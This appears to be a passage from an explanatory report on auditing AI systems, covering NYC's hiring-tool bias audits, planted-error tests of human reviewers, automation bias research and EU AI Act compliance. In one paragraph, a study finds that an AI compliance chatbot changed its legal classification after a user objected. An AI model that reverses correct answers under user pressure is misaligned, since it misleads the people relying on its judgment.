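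### What carries over to AI audits

The auditor would have the same conflict of interest here, because the benefits agency would choose and pay its auditor just as the plants did. A government could avoid this by charging every agency with a flagging system a fixed fee, putting the fees into a fund, and using the fund to pay auditors that the government assigns.

Repeat checks would also work for some items on an AI checklist. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants at the same outlet. A second auditor could likewise recheck 12 of the 60 claims that the first one sampled, without seeing the first result, to establish whether the payment continued until an official decided. An item on whether training is adequate is harder to check this way, since two honest auditors may disagree. Paying them for agreement would encourage both to write whatever they expected the other to write.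 The company may also have updated the software between the two visits, so the second auditor would need the version that the first one examined.

Gujarat also had numerical limits and a regulator that enforced them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once, so a dirty plant risked a real loss if its auditor reported honestly. Many AI audits have no such limit. An honest report of a 40% error rate may change nothing if nobody has set a maximum acceptable rate.

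Auditors also need more time to understand an AI system than a smokestack. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. This seems sensible for AI, with repeat checks to catch auditors who get too friendly with the client.

Better auditors can't help if an organisation never submits an audit. Each year, roughly three in ten plants in the experiment filed no report, under both the old and new rules. Plants that don't file usually claim they aren't eligible. Employers in New York City can make a similar claim about their hiring software.

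### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants and employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool in the city only if an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the audit on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

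The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

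The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer still picks the auditor and pays for the audit. Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* adds that the city doesn't require auditors to be approved and keeps no list of approved ones, so its rules on this point are looser than Gujarat's old ones.

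The law applies only if the tool will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two companies buy the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight in deciding whom to interview, and experience and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights the three equally and never uses the score to overrule a recruiter, so it doesn't need one. An applicant can't tell which company needs the audit, and each company judges for itself whether it does.

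### What a search of employers' websites found

In the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

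Outsiders can't tell whether the 95% of employers for which no report was found broke the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Such an employer might not use this kind of tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have paid for an audit and kept the result to itself. It might also have sent notices by email, or posted its report where nobody could find it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

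Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because ignoring the law costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so results for other kinds of work may differ.

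Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what a tool is for. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would count, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also favour collecting reports centrally in a common format. It would also help to require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement naming its hiring software and the reason for any exemption it claims. This would burden some employers that have nothing to audit, but an inspector could then test the reason, and failing to file would itself be a violation.

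Public agencies can leave the same gap. According to a later state report on New York City's own use of AI, covered in City & State (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools. The benefits agency could fill in every form honestly and still omit the flagging system if a manager classed it as a spreadsheet.

### How a published audit can mislead

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for a weak or narrow audit that makes a system look sound. Early news coverage of the New York law made this easy by sometimes reporting that companies now had to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe the published audits as incomplete evaluations of bias. They collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found that missing data on applicants' race and sex could hide many results below 0.8.

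In the city's own worked example, which uses invented figures, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the rate for white applicants stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues also mention the risk that auditors pick the data or model that gives the most attractive figures. Some employers and auditors replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so later readers couldn't see whether the results had changed.

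### The Comptroller checks the city's checking

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a report (2024-N-6) on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The report concluded that the department had no effective enforcement system, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

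The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and public posting. All 32 companies had already published audits, so the comparison didn't cover employers that had published nothing.

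DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes how the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department was a public checker with no fee to protect, but it still did a shallow job, and it took a second public body, the Comptroller, to discover this.

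The department responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to focus on complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all of the potential violations, so nobody has established how many of the 17 were real.

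The department has since gained staff and a more aggressive leader. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and that in September 2026 the commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The extra staff could answer the complaint about resources, although the department's record settlement that month, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Connecticut's law, by contrast, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants and employees about such tools but doesn't require bias audits.

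### What the form should disclose

A reader can't judge a completed form without knowing who is responsible for it, and many AI audits leave this out. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits, most of them proposals, of how AI components work together in larger systems. More than half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be.

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps a reader decide how much to rely on an answer, and it takes the agency little effort. But it doesn't remove the conflict. Plants in Gujarat openly paid their auditors, and the false readings continued. The entries below are invented.

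| Disclosure | Entry for the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Who answered | Two claims officials answered the items on daily work, the operations manager those on stopping the system, and the software company those on testing. |
| Who chose the evidence | The auditor drew the sample of claims. The manager chose the training records. |
| Who appointed and paid the auditor | The agency chose the firm and paid it $40,000, half on delivery of the report. |
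| Other ties | The agency provided 15% of the firm's income last year. One assistant owns shares in the software company. |
| Access given | The case log, the payment records and two days with the officials. |
| Access refused | The company withheld its error rates by neighbourhood, citing confidentiality. |
| Who saw the draft | The agency and the company. The auditor removed one finding after the agency produced a missing record. |
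| What the form leaves out | The agency's tool for sorting post, because it doesn't affect payments. |

The entry on other ties needs figures, because "no material conflict" leaves the auditor to decide what counts as material. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they examine and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. If an AI tool did any of the checking, the form should also name the model. *Who Audits Whom* treats an unknown connection as a lack of independence, and it makes sense to treat blanks in this part of the form the same way.

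The form needs separate entries for the access the auditor requested and the access they received, because the second doesn't show what they asked for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that more data and computing power can make some important audits possible even when a company resists giving access to its model, so the form should also record how much data and computing power the auditor received. In the example, the auditor could work around the company's refusal by using the agency's case log to calculate error rates by neighbourhood. That would cover the claims the system flagged, but not the faulty ones it missed. The agency could ask for the rest when it next renews the contract.

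## Testing whether human overseers catch errors

Even an auditor with full access and no conflict of interest might not learn whether the benefits agency's four officials notice wrong flags. The case log shows that the officials dismissed 300 of the month's 1,000 flags, but the auditor can't tell whether those were the right ones to dismiss without knowing which flags were wrong. The most direct test is to give the officials cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows.

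### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues compare two ways to check whether an organisation meets oversight requirements such as those in Article 14. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time. The researchers then measure whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override bad decisions accurately.

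A checklist is cheap, and an auditor can use much the same one for AI in hiring and in hospitals. But an auditor who ticks "adequate training" has to assume that trained officials catch more errors. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, because a designer could keep adding items on overseers' skills, working hours and so on.

An experiment can test that assumption and compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. However, planning the experiment and interpreting the results requires people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. The results may not apply to other settings. For example, checking benefit claims one at a time is a different job from staying alert for hours in a self-driving car.

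Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give clear enough results. This would save money, but a checklist can give clear results that are wrong. The surgical teams in Texas left clear records of checks that they had mostly skipped. It would be better to decide based on what is at stake. If a mistaken flag can stop a family's income, the agency should test whether its officials catch errors, however good the checklist looks. A checklist is probably enough for a tool that sorts the post.

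Some difficulties remain whichever method an organisation chooses. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so a tester may have no agreed answer to compare with the overseer's. There is also no agreement on how often to repeat a test or what the pass mark should be. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. A modest test can avoid part of this problem by covering only errors of fact, such as a claim that was flagged when nothing was wrong with it.

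### A planted-error test for the benefits agency

In a planted-error test, officials review a mixture of right and wrong outputs without knowing which are which. The agency could run one like this:

1. **Choose realistic cases.** The auditor takes closed claims from the past year, including dull ones. Two experienced officials from another office investigate each claim again without seeing the flag. The auditor drops the claims on which they disagree and reports how many there were, since dropping them makes the test easier than real work.
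2. **Plant known errors.** Each official gets 40 test claims over two months, 16 with mistaken flags and 24 with correct ones. This matches the 40% of live flags that are mistaken. The correct flags are essential, because otherwise an official who dismissed everything would get a perfect score.
3. **Keep the normal conditions.** Officials use the usual screen, have the usual 12 minutes and must still write 50 words to dismiss a flag. The 160 test claims take 32 hours, or 8% of the officials' review time, so the agency needs to move some real claims to other staff or accept a delay.
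4. **Record every decision.** The auditor counts the mistaken flags that officials dismissed and the ones they upheld, and does the same for the correct flags.
5. **Find out why officials missed errors.** Gaube and colleagues separate whether overseers have the right information, whether they notice it and whether they interpret it correctly. A missing payslip calls for a different repair from a payslip that the official opened and misread.
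6. **Repeat the test after changes.** A new version of the software, a new flagging threshold, a redesigned screen or a change of staff could each alter the result.

The choice of errors can strongly affect the test's results. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on AI answers to database questions. Checks that relied on an AI judge withheld 70–90% of the planted errors, and simpler rule-based checks withheld all of them. But the overall score withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. People may differ from automated checks, but the agency can guard against the same problem by testing overseers on mistakes the flagging system actually made.

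The share of cases with errors also affects the result, because people who search for something rare tend to miss a larger share of it than people who search for something common. If a system is wrong 4% of the time, an official would have to review 400 cases to encounter 16 errors, which takes 80 hours at 12 minutes per case. A tester could save time by putting errors in half the cases, but officials would then probably look more carefully than they do on an ordinary day.

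An official who misses an error might have got the case wrong without the system, so a missed error isn't always a sign of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a wrong output changed a person's correct first judgment. To use this measure, the agency could have officials record a first judgment before they see the flag. It should do this in a separate batch of cases, not in the main test, because forming an opinion first may make officials less likely to follow the system.

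Small tests give imprecise estimates. An official who catches 12 of 16 errors has a detection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 93%. If the four officials together catch 48 of 64, the interval narrows to about 63–85%, assuming the cases are independent. The test can therefore give a useful estimate for the office, but it is a poor basis for ranking individual officials. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* reached a similar conclusion about airport security, where judging one screener requires combining data over many planted items from a large, representative library.

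### Planting errors in live work

Airports routinely test baggage screeners while they work. Software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains that this also lets researchers see how detection changes during a shift. The EU allows screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little was known about how their performance changes over that time.

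A false flag on a real claim at the benefits agency could stop a family's payment if the official upheld it, whereas a passenger loses little if a screener misses a fictional knife. The agency should therefore test with invented claimants or copies of closed claims, and the payment system should block any action on them. Someone still has to check that the test claims haven't affected real records. A test on a copied claim could, for instance, add a fraud marker to the original claimant's file.

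Secret tests could make officials feel that their employer is trying to trap them, but announcing each test would make the results useless. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that test claims will appear during the next two months, without saying which ones they are, and to reveal each one soon after the decision. Quick feedback helps officials learn and stops them from wondering for weeks whether a strange claim was real. Beforehand, the agency should agree with staff on who will see individual results and rule out discipline for a few missed errors, since the confidence intervals would be too wide to justify it.

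Researchers who run such tests usually consult an ethics board. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, did so before recruiting law students to review court cases, and the board told them they didn't need formal approval. But the students had volunteered and the courts had already decided the cases, so an agency that tests its own employees during live work shouldn't assume it would get the same answer. It should test on a copy of the system first and move to live work only if the copy can't reproduce the normal workload.

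### Why a high override rate can mislead

After the test, the auditor has to judge the reviewer's performance from the counts. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat this as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily the reviewer calls an output wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides.

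Suppose a different system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, 40 of them wrong, and two reviewers check the same answers. Overriding an answer corrects it if it was wrong and creates an error if it was right.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden, out of 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Right answers overridden, out of 960 | 10 | 96 |
| Override rate | 4% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 10% |
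| False-alarm rate | 1% | 10% |
| Errors left after review | 10 + 10 = 20 | 36 + 96 = 132 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.0 | 0 |

Without a reviewer, there would be 40 errors. Reviewer A halves that number, while Reviewer B more than triples it despite overriding the system two and a half times as often as A. B overrides one answer in ten whether it is right or wrong, which is no better than choosing answers to override at random.

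The sensitivity measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") puts this in one number:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Half the area under the curve lies below 0, so z(0.5) = 0, and three-quarters lies below 0.67, so z(0.75) = 0.67. Reviewer A's false-alarm rate is 10 ÷ 960, or 0.0104, and z(0.0104) = −2.31, so d′ = 0.67 − (−2.31), or about 3.0. Reviewer B's two rates are both 0.1, so the terms cancel and d′ is 0, meaning Reviewer B performs at chance.

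This is a problem for anyone who uses the override rate as a sign of good oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that several guidance documents treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. Under such guidance, B could look like the more independent reviewer. The EDPS has a better criterion, which only A meets. It calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

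Which reviewer is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which d′ doesn't measure. Imagine a more suspicious Reviewer C, who overrides 36 of the 40 wrong answers and 48 of the 960 right ones. C's d′ is 2.9, almost the same as A's, but C leaves 52 errors. C is preferable only if missing a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as overriding a right one. That might be true if a wrong answer cuts off a family's income and a mistaken override only costs the agency some money.

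The measure also assumes that the evidence for right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width. It has no finite value if either rate is 0% or 100%. Analysts can adjust for such rates, but in a small test the adjustment can change d′ a lot. An auditor should always report the four counts alongside d′.

### What experiments have found

Experiments show that a wrong output can mislead even people who know the work well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a fictitious AI product they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5%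 among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group saw error-free suggestions, and the other saw suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

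*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that military cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice when they could have spotted the error themselves. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. Cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following AI advice that they could have seen was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The researchers think training may explain the gap, but they can't establish this. They also surveyed the groups at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

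The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of all the trials analysed. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer, but the effect on accuracy is the same. Counting only missed errors would leave out these cases, which is another reason to include correct outputs in a test.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The benefits agency's rule that only dismissals need a written reason may therefore discourage corrections. The agency could test this by removing the rule for half of the test claims.

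People may also become less careful over time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites earlier research in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them increasingly. When such a system later gave incorrect guidance, people were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing users after repeated exposure. An agency that tests its officials only in their first week with the software would miss any such decline.

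### Where people and AI did well together

The study by Worledge and colleagues is one of the more encouraging recent results. The researchers built an AI assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which a court can issue against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The Los Angeles court asks its staff to check that each request meets the legal requirements. The assistant recommends an answer on each requirement and quotes the supporting passages from the case file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

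Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and worked 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided. The most serious defects, such as a debt too old to sue over, were rare. Of the 11 cases with one, students correctly rejected 73% without the assistant and 82% with it, a difference of one case.

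These figures compare people who had AI with people who didn't, but comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer is more useful for judging oversight. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, and on the seventh they were slightly less accurate. The study did not show these gains to be statistically significant. It is therefore good evidence that the assistant helped the students, but weaker evidence that the students improved on the assistant. The students were also new to the work and had more time than court staff, who spend about four minutes per case.

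Reviewers probably did well here because they could check an answer faster than they could find it. A student who sees the date of the last payment, with a link to the page, can confirm it in seconds. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations of how the system reached its answer don't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, so a quotation that the reviewer can look up may be more useful.

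Evidence from live work is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. But it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught the chatbot's errors, since ignoring it entirely would have produced the same result.

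### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Green doubts that governments should rely on human oversight at all. Of the 41 policy documents in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that these policies assume people can reliably correct an algorithm, and that the evidence mostly contradicts this. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the US often overrode algorithms that recommended release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

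Green also objects that these policies make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame when something goes wrong. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy work by investigators. Yet the department's leaders had chosen the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. A reviewer can't do much about a decision to buy such a system.

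One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Another reply, based on the four conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, is that if reviewers had too little time, information or power, their failures show that their jobs were badly designed, not that oversight can't work. Green expects better design to bring some improvement but doubts that it can solve the problem, because agencies usually ask staff to find mistakes in an algorithm they adopted for predicting better than those staff.

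Whether reviewers catch errors largely depends on whether they have something to check. A law student can look up the date of a payment, but a judge has no record that shows whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green's pessimism is most convincing for predictions that reviewers can't check. At the benefits agency, an official can verify a flag that points to a payslip with the wrong total, but has much less to check if the software shows only a high fraud score.

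Green would still allow human reviewers, but before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and get approval from the public or an elected body. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would do the job, and monitoring would continue after launch. This is similar to the planted-error test, but Green presumes that oversight fails until the agency shows that it works.

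That is a reasonable presumption where mistakes can ruin someone's life, although small agencies may struggle to pay for the experiments. Several agencies that buy the same software could share the cost of a larger study and run a short local test in each office. Testing can't resolve Green's objection that some systems, such as one that expands surveillance, would be unjust even with perfect reviewers. The agency should debate that objection and run the first test before it signs the contract, while it can still decline to buy if the result is bad.

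## What the answers show about compliance with the law

The benefits agency's form doesn't support the statement "compliant with the AI Act", even if an auditor has checked every answer and the officials did well in the planted-error test. Compliance is a legal conclusion, which requires an interpretation of the law and a decision about the organisation's role, as well as the facts.

Establishing the facts may be easier than deciding how the law applies to them. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including its use by public authorities to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The company's software only picks claims for an official to review. The company might argue that this is a preparatory task, which Article 6 exempts in some cases. A claimant's lawyer might reply that the exemption never covers a system that profiles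 people. The company and the lawyer could agree on every answer on the form and still disagree about whether the system is high-risk.

An organisation's role can also change. Suppose the agency buys a tool for sorting letters and starts using it to flag claims. Under Article 25, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The EU amended this article in 2026, and Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new text. The original seller must supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system. In that case the agency would have a provider's duties but little of the evidence it needs to meet them.

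### Whose conclusion has legal effect

An auditor, a consultant or the agency's own lawyer can give an opinion on compliance. A good opinion is worth paying for, but it doesn't bind a regulator or a court.

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which investigate products and can order changes. In Germany, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Federal Network Agency is the central authority for the AI Act, while the financial regulator BaFin covers AI in regulated financial services. The European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including most of those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it adopts a non-compliance decision. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Office imposes.

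For some products, a notified body, which is an organisation approved by a national authority, must also assess the product before sale. Its certificate has legal effect because the law requires one for those products, while a consultant's certificate with the same wording would have no such effect.

### What a completed form contributes

An agency can use a form to find gaps early. If nobody at the agency can name the person who stops the system, the agency has a problem under almost any reading of Article 14, and it can fix the problem before a regulator asks.

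The form also collects the facts a lawyer needs. A lawyer who receives the case log, a sample letter to claimants and the list of account permissions can focus on the disputed question, such as whether the exemption for preparatory tasks applies. Without the form, much of the fee would pay for finding out what the software does.

A dated form can also be evidence of diligence. When authorities set a fine under Article 99, they consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the operator had taken. The agency could use the form to show that it identified a weakness in March and repaired it in April. But if the form recorded the weakness in March and nobody had acted by December, it would be good evidence that managers knew about the problem.

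Careless answers are riskier when an organisation sends them to a regulator. An operator that gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined for that alone. Before submitting an old form, an organisation should check that the answers are still true.

### A study of 12 compliance checkers

Several websites offer a quicker way to find out what the EU AI Act requires of an organisation. A user answers questions about an AI system, and the site produces a report on the requirements. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examines how well these tools work.

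The researchers searched as a software developer might and found 45 tools, which they inspected in September 2025. They kept 12 that were open to the public, carried out an actual assessment, had a reasonable number of users and followed the final text of the Act. The makers included companies, non-profit organisations, academics and the European Commission. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material, such as a model's outputs or documentation. One of the questionnaires had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

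To compare the reports, the researchers invented six cases, one for each main branch of the Act:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits
- a company that provides CV-screening software, which is high-risk
- an online shop with a chatbot, which has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI
- a provider of a general-purpose model
- an organisation that uses a spam filter, which poses minimal risk
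- a developer of a model used only for research, which is outside the Act

They entered each case into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. They also checked which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covered. The table gives the main results.

| What the article is about | Tools that covered it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (5) | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk (6) | 10 |
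| Telling people about AI and AI-made content (50) | 9 |
| List of providers' duties (16) | 6 |
| List of deployers' duties (26) | 5 |
| Risk management (9), data (10), technical documentation (11), information for deployers (13), human oversight (14) | 5 each |
| Record-keeping (12); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | 4 each |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (27) | 3 |
| Registration (49) | 3 |

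Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, and the six questionnaires that adapted to the user's answers covered none of them in any detail. A tool can classify a system with a few questions about its purpose and users, but it would need evidence about datasets, logs and working practices to assess data governance or human oversight. A company with a CV screener could therefore learn that its product is high-risk but get no help checking whether it meets the requirements. The name "compliance checker" gives the impression that a site offers this help, even though the tool may only be intended to classify systems.

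None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete, consistent or sensible before drawing a conclusion. Someone who misunderstood "biometric identification" would get the wrong result without any warning. One tool treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns remote identification in public places for law enforcement. Even a user who understood the term had to give a false answer to continue assessing a lawful system of this kind.

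One chatbot, given the same case and prompt, wrongly classified the system as prohibited when running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when running on the newer GPT-5. The researchers also show a conversation in which a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was right, but a company could use the same tactic to change a correct answer that the company didn't like. Anyone who keeps such a result should at least record the model, the date and the whole conversation.

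One tool's reports averaged 46 words and another's more than 1,000. Only four of the eight questionnaires established whether the user was a provider, a deployer or something else, so some users could receive a list of another organisation's duties. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The reports also contained 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", but 168 of them weren't instructions that a user could carry out. For example, a shop owner who reads "You need to follow these transparency obligations" wouldn't learn from it what to put on the website.

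Tao and colleagues conclude that organisations should use these tools for initial orientation and never as evidence of compliance. The study supports this well but has limits. The researchers didn't determine the correct legal answer for every output, so the table shows which articles the tools addressed, not how often they got the law right. The 48 reports came from only eight questionnaires. Counting hedges is a rough measure, because a tool should write "may" when it lacks an important fact. Some tools may have improved since September 2025.

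This kind of information goes out of date quickly. The study's timetable for the Act, for example, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of most remaining duties but does not mention the amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### How a high-risk system gets onto the market

The Act has its own procedure for deciding whether a high-risk system is ready for sale. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes its two routes: internal control under Annex VI and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. Both require evidence from the system's design, development and use, including monitoring after sale.

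Under internal control, the provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, without needing outside approval first. Most Annex III uses, including benefits and recruitment, take this route. Providers of biometric systems may choose it only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body.

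AI in products covered by their own EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through that law's assessment procedure. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. After the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer can do this for a high-risk AI system only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.

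The company that sells the flagging software would therefore assess itself, but this assessment would have much more legal weight than a voluntary checklist. The law prescribes what the company must examine, and the company takes responsibility for the result by signing the declaration. A regulator can later ask for the evidence and reject the conclusion.

Providers also have to decide what counts as good evidence. Buscemi and colleagues break the Act's requirements into specific checks, which are either controls, such as procedures and records, or tests of how the system behaves. They list seven checks for human agency and oversight, all of them controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. A company could carry out all seven without measuring whether anybody notices a wrong flag, so adding a test like the one with planted errors would be wise.

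### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the extension to delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

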